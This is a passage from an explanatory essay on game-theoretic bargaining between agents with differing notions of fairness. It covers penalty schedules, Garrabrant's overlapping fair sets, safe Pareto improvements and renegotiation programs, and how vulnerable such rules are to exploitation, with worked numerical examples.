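Armstrong's rule also guarantees each player a minimum payoff. Each player gets what some deal on the frontier would give it, so it never gets less than it would from the frontier deal it likes least. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, which summarises 2024 work by DiGiovanni and colleagues, points out that Yudkowsky's joint procedure provides this guarantee if everyone uses it, but that he did not prove that each player would choose to take part. In the running example, the guaranteed minimum is 0, because the frontier includes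 deals that give one player 10 and the other 0.

### The dispute over indifference

Yudkowsky objected that Armstrong's outcome was not what he had in mind, because his principle requires the other side to lose too. At (11, 12), the first agent gets less than its fair 12, but the second gets exactly 12, so the deal narrowly fails that requirement. Armstrong answered that his outcome was better for both sides than Yudkowsky's, and was the best they could do if neither may get more than the other considers fair.

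The difference between the two proposals matters because they create different incentives. Under the mutual-cap rule, player 1's notion of fairness determines player 2's payoff but doesn't affect player 1's own. If player 1 claims that (9, 2) is fair, player 2 gets 2 instead of 6.67, but player 1 still gets 6, so it has no incentive to make or avoid this claim.

The table shows how a penalty changes this. In the middle column, both players apply the penalty and hold their original notions of fairness. In the last column, player 1 claims (9, 2) and caps player 2 at 2, while player 2 applies the penalty.

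| Penalty *k* | Original notions of fairness | Player 1 claims (9, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (mutual-cap outcome) | (6, 6.67) | (6, 2) |
| 0.01 | (5.99, 6.66) | (5.94, 2) |
| 0.1 | (5.86, 6.59) | (5.40, 2) |
| 0.5 | (4.89, 5.78) | (3, 2) |

The commenter who described "pirates" raised them as an objection to Armstrong's rule. With no penalty, a pirate would break the tie by claiming (9, 2) or something more extreme, because that is worse for player 2. With a penalty of 0.01, claiming (9, 2) leaves the pirate 0.06 worse off than accepting (6, 8). Since a pirate cares about its own payoff first, it accepts (6, 8), and player 2 gets everything it considers fair.

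The same commenter also considered "petty sadists", agents that place a small positive value on the other side's losses. Suppose player 1 would give up 0.05 units of its own payoff to reduce player 2's payoff by a whole unit. A penalty of 0.01 would not deter player 1, because it would lose only 0.01 for every unit player 2 loses, but a penalty of 0.1 would. In general, *k* must be larger than the amount the other side would give up for each unit of harm. Yudkowsky added that the penalty must outweigh what an agent could gain from counterparts that accept unfair deals, which depends on how common such counterparts are.

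Another reader described Armstrong's rule as the special case of Yudkowsky's with no penalty. A harsher penalty gives other agents a stronger reason to adopt the penalizing agent's notion of fairness, but it also destroys more value when they honestly disagree. The reader thought an agent that could reliably commit never to give in to blackmail should use no penalty.

The penalty is a threat to make the other side lose something unless it changes its idea of fairness, and the commenter who described the pirates called it "pure blackmail". The commenter rejects many kinds of blackmail but defended this one because the agent imposing the penalty loses almost nothing by carrying it out, and an indifferent agent loses nothing by complying. The commenter also conceded that penalties would shrink towards zero if sufficiently intelligent agents could read each other's decision procedures perfectly,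 so on this view the penalty is like "training wheels" for cooperation.

That concession seems too generous. Reading an agent's code can show that the agent isn't a pirate, but its designer still had to give it some notion of fairness. If nobody applies a penalty, the designer of player 1 gets the same payoff from a reasonable notion as from one under which (9, 2) is fair. A designer who dislikes the other side, or who was careless, has no incentive to choose the reasonable one. A penalty of 0.01 provides that incentive, and it lowers each player's payoff by about a hundredth of a unit in the running example when they honestly disagree.

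With a zero penalty, a player can also make threats that it would lose nothing by carrying out. Armstrong acknowledged that, because his outcome is below the frontier, the players could go on to negotiate improvements, and that this would create room for blackmail. Each could offer to moderate its notion of fairness if the other did the same, but player 1 could also threaten to claim (9, 2) unless player 2 moved towards its position. When a reader raised this problem, the reply was that every system has it, even one that picks a player at random and lets that player dictate the outcome, because each player could still promise to be a kinder dictator if the other promised the same, and a crueller one otherwise. A small penalty still helps, because a threat is less believable if the player making it would lose something by carrying it out.

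### Fair sets that must overlap

The schedules so far apply to two players who choose among deals. *Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining* (Garrabrant, 2017) generalised the idea to any finite number of players choosing actions in a game. The work grew out of a search for a program that would always cooperate with itself but never be exploited on average, even slightly. Garrabrant developed it with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon.

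Each player chooses a mixed strategy, and an outcome *r* is a list of everyone's mixed strategies. Player *i* has a fair set *F*ᵢ, which contains the outcomes in which it does not think it is being exploited. "Fair" here means only fair to player *i*, which may be happy to exploit others.

The fair set has to come from a response rule, *f*ᵢ. The rule takes an outcome and returns a set of strategies for player *i*. An outcome is in the fair set exactly when the strategy player *i* is already using is one of those that the rule returns for that outcome. The rule must also meet three conditions:

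- It always returns at least one strategy.
- If it returns two strategies, it also returns every mixture of them.
- It has a closed graph. If a sequence of outcomes approaches a limit, and a sequence of permitted responses to them also approaches a limit, the limiting response must be permitted at the limiting outcome.

A rule that meets these conditions is called a Kakutani map, after the mathematician whose theorem the proof uses. The conditions imply that, whatever the other players do, each player has some strategy that leaves it unexploited. For example, a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma could not treat mutual cooperation as the only fair outcome, because it would then have no acceptable response to a player who defects. It would also have to count mutual defection as fair.

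Garrabrant's procedure chooses an outcome that is Pareto-optimal among those in every player's fair set, which requires the fair sets to have at least one outcome in common. The proof that they do starts by combining the players' response rules into one rule that takes an outcome and returns every list of strategies in which each player uses one of its permitted responses. This combined rule is also a Kakutani map. By Kakutani's theorem, such a map on a closed, bounded and convex set has a fixed point, which is a point that belongs to the set the map returns for it. The simplest case is a continuous function that takes and returns numbers between 0 and 1. Its graph must touch the diagonal, where the output equals the input. At a fixed point of the combined rule, every player is using a strategy its own rule permits, so the outcome is in every fair set.

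The set of shared outcomes is also closed and bounded, so a continuous utility function reaches a maximum on it. One can therefore select the shared outcomes that are best for player 1, then those among them that are best for player 2, and so on through all the players. Any outcome that remains is Pareto-optimal among the shared outcomes, because no other shared outcome is better for one player without being worse for another.

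If every player's rule returned its best replies to what the others were doing, the shared outcomes would be exactly the game's Nash equilibria. Other rules allow players to cooperate where best replies would not.

### Three pairs of players

Garrabrant illustrates the procedure with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which player 1 cooperates with probability *p* and player 2 with probability *q*. Their payoffs are

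*u*₁ = 2*q* − *p* and *u*₂ = 2*p* − *q*.

Both get 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. A lone defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

In the first example, each player considers itself exploited if the other gets more. Player 2 gets more than player 1 when *p* is greater than *q*, so player 1's fair set is *p* ≤ *q*, and player 2's is *q* ≤ *p*. Player 1's response rule can be to cooperate with the smaller of the probabilities *p* and *q*. The fair sets overlap where *p* = *q*. Both players' payoffs then equal *p*, so the only Pareto-optimal choice is for both to cooperate with certainty.

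In the second example, each player thinks the other should always cooperate while it cooperates only 90 per cent of the time. This would give it 1.1 and the other player 0.8. Each player also applies a penalty of 0.1, so for every unit by which its own payoff falls below 1.1, it wants the other's payoff to fall 0.1 below 0.8. Player 1 therefore accepts an outcome if

0.8 − *u*₂ ≥ 0.1(1.1 − *u*₁).

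Substituting the payoffs and collecting terms gives 2.1*p* ≤ 1.2*q* + 0.69, or

*p* ≤ (40*q* + 23)/70.

Player 2's condition is the same with *p* and *q* exchanged. The two conditions overlap in a kite-shaped region, and the best point for both players is the corner where the two limits meet. At that corner *p* = *q*, so 70*p* = 40*p* + 23. Both players therefore cooperate with probability 23/30, and each gets a payoff of about 0.77.

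This is the same descending schedule, written in terms of actions. Without the penalty, the players would reach the mutual-cap outcome of (0.8, 0.8), so the penalty lowers each player's payoff by 1/30. Disagreement lowers it much more, since both would have got 1 by always cooperating.

Demanding a larger share leaves a player worse off in this case. If a player who insists on 1.1 meets one from the first example, who only refuses to get less than the other, they also end up cooperating with probability 23/30. The greedier player gets 0.77 but would have got 1 by adopting the other's notion of fairness.

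Garrabrant notes that different numbers might not produce valid fair sets. For example, the penalty could be too steep. If player 2 always defects, player 1 can best limit the damage by defecting too, which gives both players 0. Player 1 then falls 1.1 short of its fair payoff, and player 2 falls 0.8 short of what player 1 allows it. If the penalty were greater than 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73, even mutual defection would not satisfy player 1, so player 1 would have no acceptable response to a defector.

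In the third example, player 1 is the same as in the first. Player 2 always cooperates and considers any outcome fair as long as it cooperates. The shared outcomes are those in which *q* = 1, and player 1 may cooperate with any probability *p*. If player 1 always cooperates, both get 1. If it always defects, it gets 2 and player 2 gets −1. Increasing *p* helps player 2 and hurts player 1, so all of these outcomes are Pareto-optimal within the shared set.

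### What the theorem leaves open

The third example shows that the procedure does not always lead to a unique outcome. Garrabrant allows an arbitrary choice when there are several optima, but that choice can matter as much as the original bargaining problem. If the procedure first chooses what is best for player 1, as in the proof, player 1 defects against an unconditional cooperator, whereas both players cooperate if player 2 comes first.

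A reader suggested repeatedly applying the players' notions of fairness to the remaining outcomes until the set stopped shrinking. The reply was that the proof depends on each player being able to rule out outcomes by changing its own action. Once the options are restricted to a Pareto frontier, players can no longer do this independently, so the argument for a shared fair outcome no longer holds.

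The shared outcomes may also all be bad. Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma accepts only its own favourite deal or any outcome in which it defects. Suitable response rules exist for both fair sets, so the theorem applies, but if the players have different favourite deals, the only outcome they share is mutual defection. The theorem guarantees that agents with valid fair sets share at least one outcome, but that outcome can be "no deal". How much better they do depends on whether their fair sets include compromises, as the descending schedules do.

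The proof also does not show that players benefit from the fair sets they have. It takes those sets as given, even if a designer chose them to gain an advantage. The slope in the second example gives the other player an incentive to be reasonable, but Garrabrant's conditions do not require one.

Kakutani's theorem shows that a fixed point exists but not how to reach it, so finding a shared optimum is a separate problem. Garrabrant had in mind agents with something like a reflective oracle, an idealised device that can answer questions about what programs will do, even programs that consult the same device. *Distributed Cooperation*, a later post by another writer, describes a procedure for reaching the kind of Pareto-optimal equilibrium that Garrabrant's approach calls for.

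Players who have preferences but no power create another difficulty. Garrabrant's follow-up, *Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima*, adds a third player to the first example. This player has no actions, and its payoff is −*u*₁ − *u*₂, so it loses whatever the other two gain together. Every outcome is now Pareto-optimal, because anything that helps the first two players hurts the third. The procedure could therefore choose any outcome with *p* = *q*, including mutual defection, solely because the third player would prefer it.

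Garrabrant solves this by having each player specify whose actions its payoff and fair set depend on. Groups of players that depend only on one another settle on an outcome first, and the others then take that outcome as fixed. The first two players do not depend on the third, so they can ignore its preferences and cooperate. With infinitely many players, an outcome of this kind may not exist, so Garrabrant uses a weaker definition of optimality.

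A commenter found a simple way to defeat the solution. Suppose the third player must choose whether to give one ten-billionth of a unit of utility to player 1 or player 2. The first two players' payoffs now depend on the third's action, so they can no longer settle the matter without it, and mutual defection is again a permitted outcome. Garrabrant agreed that the first two players should still ignore the third, but acknowledged that the group had not found a definition of dependence that would let them.

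## How much value is lost, and can it be recovered?

Under the acceptance-probability rule, a bargainer discourages unfair demands by sometimes rejecting a deal that both sides want. Very little value is lost when the two sides' notions of fairness nearly agree. The loss grows as those notions differ more, and it can become severe when conflict is dangerous or when many parties must consent.

### The size of the loss

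Suppose the proposer gets nothing without a deal. The responder thinks the proposer deserves *F*, and the proposer demands *k* more than that. The responder accepts with a probability just under *F*/(*F* + *k*), so it refuses with a probability slightly above

1 − *F*/(*F* + *k*) = *k*/(*F* + *k*).

If a refusal leaves both sides with nothing, this is also the fraction of the deal's value that they lose on average.

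| Demand above the proposer's fair payoff | Loss on a single deal | Loss if ten such lotteries must all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 38.6% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 61.4% |
| 25% | 20.0% | 89.3% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 98.3% |
| 100% | 50.0% | 99.9% |

For small disagreements the loss is roughly *k*/*F*, so halving the disagreement halves the loss.

The last column describes, for example, a treaty with ten clauses that fails if the responder rejects any of them. If the proposer asks for 10 per cent too much in every clause and the responder draws a separate lot for each, the treaty is accepted only 39 per cent of the time. The proposer then expects about 42 per cent of what a fair treaty would have given it, which is far more punishment than deterrence requires. The responder should add up the clauses and draw once. The total demand is still 10 per cent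 too high, so the treaty fails about 9 per cent of the time. A concession in one clause can then also offset an excessive demand in another.

A single random draw is harder to arrange when several parties must each consent. If ten countries each think the proposer is asking for 10 per cent too much, and each makes its own draw to decide whether to refuse, the treaty fails 61 per cent of the time. They can avoid this only by agreeing to share one draw.

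### Rare breakdowns

When the proposer's disagreement payoff *d* is not zero, the responder refuses with probability slightly above *k*/(*F* + *k* − *d*). As in the game of Chicken, the worse conflict is for the proposer, the less often the responder has to refuse. Suppose the proposer's fair payoff is 50, it demands 60, and a war would leave it with −1,000. The responder has to refuse slightly more than 10/1,060 of the time, or about once in 106 disputes.

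The proposer loses *F* + *k* − *d* with each refusal. Multiplying this by the probability of refusal gives *k*, so the proposer's average loss is 10 whether a breakdown means a war or a missed sale. But if disputes that can end in war keep recurring, one eventually will. After 75 such disputes, at least one war is more likely than not.

The formula also includes only the proposer's losses, not harm to the responder or bystanders. If war leaves the responder with −10,000, the same one-in-106 risk means it loses an average of about 94 units per dispute, even though the dispute is over only 10. The responder may also misjudge *d*. If it believes war would leave the proposer with −100 when the true figure is −1,000, it refuses 10/160 of the time, or about one time in 16, which causes more than six times as many wars as deterrence requires.

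### Why the parties cannot simply try again

After a refusal, both sides would still gain by agreeing on how to split the money. But a proposer that expects a second chance has less to lose if its first offer is refused.

In the ten-dollar example, suppose the proposer demands $6 where $5 is fair, and that after a refusal the two settle for $3 each and give up the remaining $4. If the responder still accepts five times in six, the proposer expects $5.50, which is more than the $5 it would get from a fair demand. It would expect the same $5.50 if, after a refusal, it could turn to another buyer worth $3 instead.

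To restore the deterrent, the responder has to replace *d* in its formula with the proposer's fallback payoff of $3. This lowers the break-even probability to (5 − 3)/(6 − 3), or two-thirds. The proposer again expects $5, while the responder expects $3.67 instead of $3.33. The fallback recovers some value, but only because the responder became stricter.

The responder gains most when the fallback gives the proposer exactly $5 and the responder $4. The break-even probability is then zero, so the responder always rejects the demand and the two use the fallback. This is the mutual-cap outcome, in which each side gets what the other considers fair for it. Together they keep $9 of the $10, compared with $8.33 under the lottery. A good enough fallback can therefore replace the lottery, provided that both sides accept it and that it never gives the proposer more than the responder considers fair.

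### Improvements that need no forecast

Agreeing on a fallback is hard for the same reason that agreeing on a deal is hard. Each side expects, or pretends to expect, that the original negotiation would have gone its way. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for changes that would help both sides no matter how the original negotiation would have gone.

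In one example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each leaves the decision to a trusted representative, who can demand the desert or yield it, and can send either the army or only the country's leader. Sending the army is better whatever the other side does, so by default both representatives send armies, and if both demand the desert there is a devastating war. The countries can instead order their representatives to leave the armies at home but to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face the same choice with the same incentives, so they should demand or yield exactly as they would have with armies. If they would have gone to war, the leaders now clash harmlessly instead. Each country makes its order conditional on the other's, because otherwise one of them could gain by sending its army.

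A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. Oesterheld and Conitzer's example assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Neither country needs to estimate the probability of war or decide who deserves the desert.

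Ruling out every possible loss also rules out some good bargains. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a game in which the players' representatives may end up at (4, 0) or (0, 4), when the players could arrange (3, 3) instead. If each lopsided outcome happens half the time, both players average 2 and would gain by switching to (3, 3). But the switch is not safe, because whoever would have got 4 gets 3, so a safe change has to leave both lopsided outcomes as they are.

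### A renegotiation program, step by step

Transparent agents can build such an improvement into their own code. A renegotiation program makes its usual demand and, if conflict results, proposes a less harmful outcome to a counterpart that does the same. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, gives an example in which two agents negotiate over their shares of a successor AI's values. If they fail to agree, each will try to seize control. Agent A's original program always demands 50 per cent. Agent B's demands 80 per cent and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 per cent, so the device goes off.

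With renegotiation programs, the negotiation runs as follows:

1. Each program reads the other's code and checks whether it is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, A demands 50 per cent and B demands 80 per cent with the doomsday device behind it, just as before.
2. If both are renegotiation programs, they still demand 50 and 80 per cent.
3. Because the demands are incompatible, each program proposes a replacement for the outcome that would follow. In the example, both propose that the agents attempt their takeovers without any doomsday device.
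4. If the proposals match, both programs carry them out. If they don't, the original conflict goes ahead.

Neither agent has lowered its demand or accepted the other's idea of fairness. They still struggle for control, so most of the value of an agreement may be lost, but the worst outcome no longer happens. The agents could recover more of the value by proposing a simulated war and honouring its result, or by proposing a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as it would have in a real war.

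### Would each agent choose to renegotiate?

If both agents use such programs, neither ends up worse off than under the original ones. An agent might still decline to use one, for fear that its willingness to soften a conflict will encourage the other side to push harder. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines when this fear is unfounded.

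In the model, each player submits a program without knowing the other's, and the programs then read each other and act. Each player chooses the program that does best given its beliefs about the other player. Those beliefs may be wrong, so two sensible players can end up in conflict. For example, two AI assistants must schedule a meeting in one of three slots. Slot 1 gives payoffs of (3, 1), slot 2 gives (1, 3), slot 3 gives (1, 1), and no meeting gives both nothing. If each expects the other to back down, each insists on its preferred slot and the meeting never happens. Renegotiation programs could turn every such mismatch into a meeting in slot 3.

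If a player adds renegotiation to its program and the counterpart doesn't renegotiate, or proposes a different replacement, both play as they originally would have. If the counterpart proposes the same replacement, both do at least as well as before. Renegotiating therefore never hurts, as long as the counterpart doesn't treat a renegotiation program more harshly than the original program inside it. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players are certain this condition holds, and that a player who is indifferent chooses to renegotiate.

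The proposals must still match, and two agents who disagree about the fair deal may also disagree about the best replacement for a war. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI (safe Pareto improvement) selection problem. They suggest that a player could accept whatever improvement the others ask for, provided that nobody could safely improve it further. This avoids the war but lets the others choose the improvement.

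### Offering a set instead of a point

DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program offer a whole set of replacements. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome that is Pareto-optimal within the overlap. In the scheduling game, player 1 can offer its favourite outcome, (3, 1), along with everything that is worse for both players. It gets (3, 1) from a generous counterpart and still gets something from a less generous one. A program that could name only one outcome would have to choose between seeking the best result and improving its chances of a match.

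The players have to use the same rule for picking from the overlap, but it doesn't matter much which one, because each can adjust its set to make up for a rule that favours the other side. The researchers compare the choice of rule to agreeing on a programming language.

Each player's set also has to depend on the counterpart's program. Suppose player 1 always included (1, 1) as a last resort. This would rescue some negotiations that would otherwise fail. But with other counterparts, the two sets already overlap at an outcome that is better for player 1 and worse for player 2, and the shared rule might now pick (1, 1) instead. Player 1 therefore wants to include (1, 1) only against counterparts where it helps.

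DiGiovanni and colleagues use such conditional sets to prove that players can secure a minimum payoff, which they call the Pareto meet minimum, without agreeing in advance on a particular replacement. It is the lowest payoff a player gets in any Pareto-efficient outcome, so in the scheduling game it is 1 for each player.

Adding a fight to the running example shows how the players reach it. The frontier still runs from (0, 10) through (6, 8) to (10, 0), and the players can still walk away with (0, 0), but incompatible demands now lead to a fight that leaves both with −20. Each player gets 0 in its worst outcome on the frontier, so the Pareto meet minimum is (0, 0). Each player adds to its set every outcome in which the other player gets exactly 0 and it gets anything from 0 to 10. The two additions overlap only at (0, 0), so the players walk away instead of fighting.

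Player 1 has little reason to leave these outcomes out. If player 2's set contains none of them, nothing changes, and if it contains some, the result is at least as good for player 1 as before. This requires another assumption about beliefs, namely that player 2 won't respond to the addition by withdrawing outcomes that player 1 prefers. It also requires that if the players add outcomes at least as good for both as the shared rule's original choice, the rule's new choice is at least as good for both too.

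Some beliefs give a player no reason to offer more than the guaranteed minimum. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* illustrates this with two countries dividing a territory worth 100, where a war costs each of them 50. An efficient division can give a country anything from all of the territory to none of it, so the guaranteed minimum is 0 for each. If one country is almost certain that the other will propose the first country's favourite division as the replacement for war, its best plan is to propose that division too, because a more generous offer could only reduce its own share. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that in any game where the players' interests partly conflict, some beliefs lead to no improvement on the minimum, even if the players can renegotiate repeatedly.

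### All efficient outcomes, or only the demands?

The agenda overstates what the theorem proves. According to DiGiovanni, no agent ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. In the running example, conceding gives player 1 a payoff of 6 and player 2 a payoff of 6.67, so this would guarantee the mutual-cap outcome.

But the paper's definition takes the minimum over every efficient outcome of the game, including deals neither player has asked for, such as (0, 10) and (10, 0). The theorem therefore guarantees only (0, 0). The two descriptions agree when both sides demand everything, as two maximally aggressive countries might, but differ when the demands are moderate, as they are likely to be in a dispute about fairness.

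| What the players do | No deal gives (0, 0) | Incompatible demands lead to (−20, −20) |
|---|---|---|
| Both insist on their own fair point | (0, 0) | (−20, −20) |
| They reach the Pareto meet minimum | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Player 1 proposes, player 2 uses the acceptance-probability rule | just under (6, 6) | just under (6, 6) |
| Player 2 proposes, player 1 uses the acceptance-probability rule | just under (5, 6.67) | just under (4.76, 6.67) |
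| They reach the mutual-cap outcome | (6, 6.67) | (6, 6.67) |

The theorem therefore prevents the fight but does not recover the missed deal, so it recovers nothing in the original version of the example, which has no fight. It helps more when even the worst efficient deal is worth having, as in the scheduling game.

The same programs can produce the mutual-cap outcome if each player offers every outcome that gives the other no more than the offering player considers fair. The proof does not show that each player would choose to offer this set regardless of what it believes about the other. The Pareto meet minimum is a lower but firmer guarantee. It depends only on the game, so neither player can change it by adopting a more self-serving notion of fairness.

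### Softer conflict, higher demands

All these guarantees are relative to the payoff an agent's original program would have got, but an agent that knows it can renegotiate may write a different original program.

Suppose that in the version with the fight, player 2 can settle for 6.67 or hold out for 9.33. If holding out fails, player 2 gets −20, so holding out is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 9 per cent. If failure instead leads to (0, 0), that threshold rises to 29 per cent. The fallback makes each failure less harmful but also makes the higher demand more attractive, much as insurance can encourage people to take risks.

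Participation independence is meant to protect a counterpart against this. An agent has this property if it makes the same demands as it would if its counterpart refused to take part in the improvement. In the doomsday example, A's program demands 50 per cent from every agent, whether or not that agent renegotiates. B can see from the code that taking part will not make A demand more. B's bargaining position is then no worse than if it had refused, and the fallback can only help. In the model of DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, participation independence holds automatically, because the players choose their programs independently and each program makes the same demand whether or not the counterpart takes part.

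Participation independence doesn't stop an agent from demanding more of everyone. DiGiovanni gives the example of an agent that demands 60 per cent whether or not the counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50 if it had known in advance that the counterpart would refuse. This agent satisfies participation independence but not a stricter condition that the agenda calls foreknowledge independence. Counterparts that never renegotiate now face a demand for 60 per cent and the full losses from conflict, so the improvement has made fights with them more likely. Researchers disagree about whether counterparts would insist on the stricter condition, and the agenda leaves the question open.

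Participation independence is also hard to reconcile with the acceptance-probability rule. A responder that accepts the $6 demand with probability 5/6 from everyone satisfies participation independence, but if refusals lead to a fallback of $3 each, the proposer expects $5.50 and the responder is exploitable. Accepting with probability only 2/3 from proposers that renegotiate restores the deterrent, but the responder then bargains harder against those that take part. The agenda's informal argument suggests offering only fallbacks that are no better for the other side than conceding completely. A responder that insists on its fair point and falls back to the mutual-cap outcome meets this condition, but one that accepts unfair demands by lottery does not, because the proposer keeps the chance of winning $6 as well as the fallback.

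The published proof has a related flaw. DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with pointing out that the paper's Algorithm 2, the program with conditional sets, offers its fallback to any counterpart with the same general type of program, however aggressively that counterpart renegotiates. In the version with the fight, player 2 can withdraw every compromise from its set and still count on getting 0 instead of −20. Player 2 then has much less reason to include a deal that player 1 would like, which undermines the assumption that player 2 won't respond by withdrawing such deals. The likely repair is to offer the fallback only to counterparts that don't bargain harder because of it. This looks straightforward, but according to the agenda, the researchers still have to confirm formally that it works. Until they do, the guaranteed minimum is unproven for the published program and only a plausible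 conjecture for the repaired one.

The repair would still rely on agents adjusting their demands to the details of each other's code. An agent might respond only to less detailed information, such as whether the other side uses safe Pareto improvements at all, perhaps because it fears that using more detail would make it easier to exploit. It could then bargain harder against everyone who uses them, including those whose fallbacks are conditional.

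An agent also has to verify what the other program would have done in situations that never arise. B can't infer from A's actual demand of 50 per cent what A would have demanded if B had refused to renegotiate. In principle B can determine this from a program's code, but it may not be able to from a company's published policy or a trained neural network. DiGiovanni suggests that an agent might instead adopt a surrogate goal, which means coming to care about something new and otherwise unimportant so that others direct their threats at that. Counterparts would then need to verify only the change of goal, though whether this is enough is an open question.

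Finally, the proof assumes that the players commit independently. An agent that moves first may hope to influence the other's commitment, which can lead to a commitment race. The agenda reports unpublished work in which the core argument seems to hold without this assumption, but treats the question as unsettled.

### Promises that anyone can check afterwards

Some of these problems disappear if the parties promise only things that others can observe. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study safe Pareto improvements that use such promises and do not require the parties to read each other's code.

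In one example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If both make announcements, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, each gets −10. The countries agree to write their choices on paper and reveal them at the same time. They then carry out a lottery over real actions that turns each payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2.

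| Choices on paper | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | (2, 2) | (3.2, 3.2) |
| One sends its navy | (5, 0) | (5, 2) |
| Both send their navies | (−10, −10) | (−4, −4) |

(The paper lists −5.5 for the last outcome, but its formula, an equal lottery between two announcements and two navies, gives −4.) The country that yields gets its extra value from joint arrangements that neither country would risk without a binding promise.

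This avoids the problem of higher demands because every payoff changes by the same formula, so the countries' incentives stay the same. In both versions, a country does better by sending its navy if it thinks the other has less than a 3/13 chance, or about 23 per cent, of doing so. A renegotiation program that makes only the conflict less harmful would raise that threshold, making it more tempting to send the navy. The paper game cancels this added temptation by also rewarding the country that yields. However, when both countries choose their navies, they still have to fight half the time.

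The method needs peaceful outcomes that leave some room for improvement. If the players might reach either of two deals on the Pareto frontier, both deals must stay unchanged, and with two players no formula can then improve any other outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, prove that this obstacle remains even if players can promise to destroy some of their own payoff. The obstacle rules out the method for the running example, where the players disagree over two frontier deals.

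Side payments, which are transfers of utility that both players value equally, make such improvements much more common. The researchers generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player. The basic method could improve 9 per cent of them, and the version with side payments could improve 46 per cent. In about 70 per cent of the games that side payments could improve, only one player could gain. Where both could gain, side payments made it harder to agree on an improvement because the players could also redistribute the gains. Random payoffs are a poor model of bargaining, so these figures are better for comparing methods than for predicting how often real disputes have a remedy.

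An outsider can help even where side payments between the players cannot. In one version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver −9, and every other outcome gives the two a total of 6. The drivers write down their choices and agree that if both choose to go straight, they will do something safe instead and pay an outsider 24. Nobody crashes, but each driver still ends up with −9, so choosing to go straight is as risky as before. Before playing, they sell the outsider the right to this payment. If each driver chooses to go straight one time in six, the payment is due one time in 36, so the right is worth 24/36, or two-thirds. Selling it at that price raises the drivers' expected total from 5.33 to 6, the most they could get.

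This recovers nearly all of the loss without weakening the deterrent, but it works only if the drivers can pay as much as the crash would have cost them, and no payment could match the damage from a doomsday device. The drivers must also sell the right before they commit to a strategy, because otherwise they could raise its price by making a crash more likely. Transparency makes this difficult, because a buyer that can already read their programs will pay more for reckless ones, which gives their designers a reason to write them.

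## Can an agent that follows such a rule still be exploited?

The acceptance-probability rule assumes that the opponent makes a single, final demand, that the responder knows the opponent's payoffs, and that the opponent has nobody else to deal with. Under those conditions, an unfair demand always lowers the opponent's expected payoff. If any of them fails, an unfair demand can raise that payoff, and the responder has to change either its acceptance probability or the terms on which it negotiates.

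### Self-serving notions of fairness

Suppose two agents divide 100 units, get nothing without a deal, and the responder considers an even split fair. If the opponent starts demanding 60 as its fair share, sincerely or not, the responder accepts just under 83.3 per cent of the time. The opponent then gets slightly less than 50 on average, so it does a little worse than if it had accepted an even split.

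The shift can still pay if some agents are doves that accept anything. Let *q* be the fraction of doves in the population, *k* the amount by which the opponent raises its demand, and *L* the loss it expects when it makes that demand of an agent that follows the rule. An opponent that treats everyone alike gains *k* from each dove and loses *L* with everyone else. The higher demand therefore gains it nothing as long as (1 − *q*)*L* is at least *qk*, which means

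*L* ≥ *qk*/(1 − *q*).

If one agent in ten is a dove and the opponent demands 10 units too many, *L* must be at least 1.11. The opponent's expected payoff from demanding 60 can then be at most 48.89, so the responder can accept at most 81.5 per cent of the time. The responder loses little, since its expected payoff from the offer falls from 33.3 to 32.6. The table shows the highest acceptance probability that removes the opponent's gain from demanding too much.

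| Opponent's demand | No doves | 5% doves | 10% doves | 25% doves | 50% doves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83.3% | 82.5% | 81.5% | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| 70 | 71.4% | 69.9% | 68.3% | 61.9% | 42.9% |
| 90 | 55.6% | 53.2% | 50.6% | 40.7% | 11.1% |

If one agent in ten is a dove, Yudkowsky's exponent would have to rise from 1.01 to about 1.17 to remove the gain from every demand up to the full 100. If more than half the population are doves, the others can't deter a demand for the full 100 even by always refusing it, because the doves alone give the opponent more than 50 on average.

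Descending schedules have to be steep enough for the same reason, as Yudkowsky argued in the discussion of *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Without a penalty, a single soft agent is enough to tempt everyone else into adopting a greedier notion of fairness, and agents that adopt one destroy a lot of value when they meet each other. Under the acceptance-probability rule, two agents that each consider 60 their fair share complete a deal only two times in three.

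However, a transparent opponent can single out the doves. One participant in the same discussion described such opponents, which change their notion of fairness when that helps them exploit someone but not when it would harm them. Steeper refusals do not discourage these opponents, and they lose more value when agents honestly disagree about what is fair. They are worth that loss only against opponents that cannot tell doves from other agents, or whose designers must choose one demand in advance.

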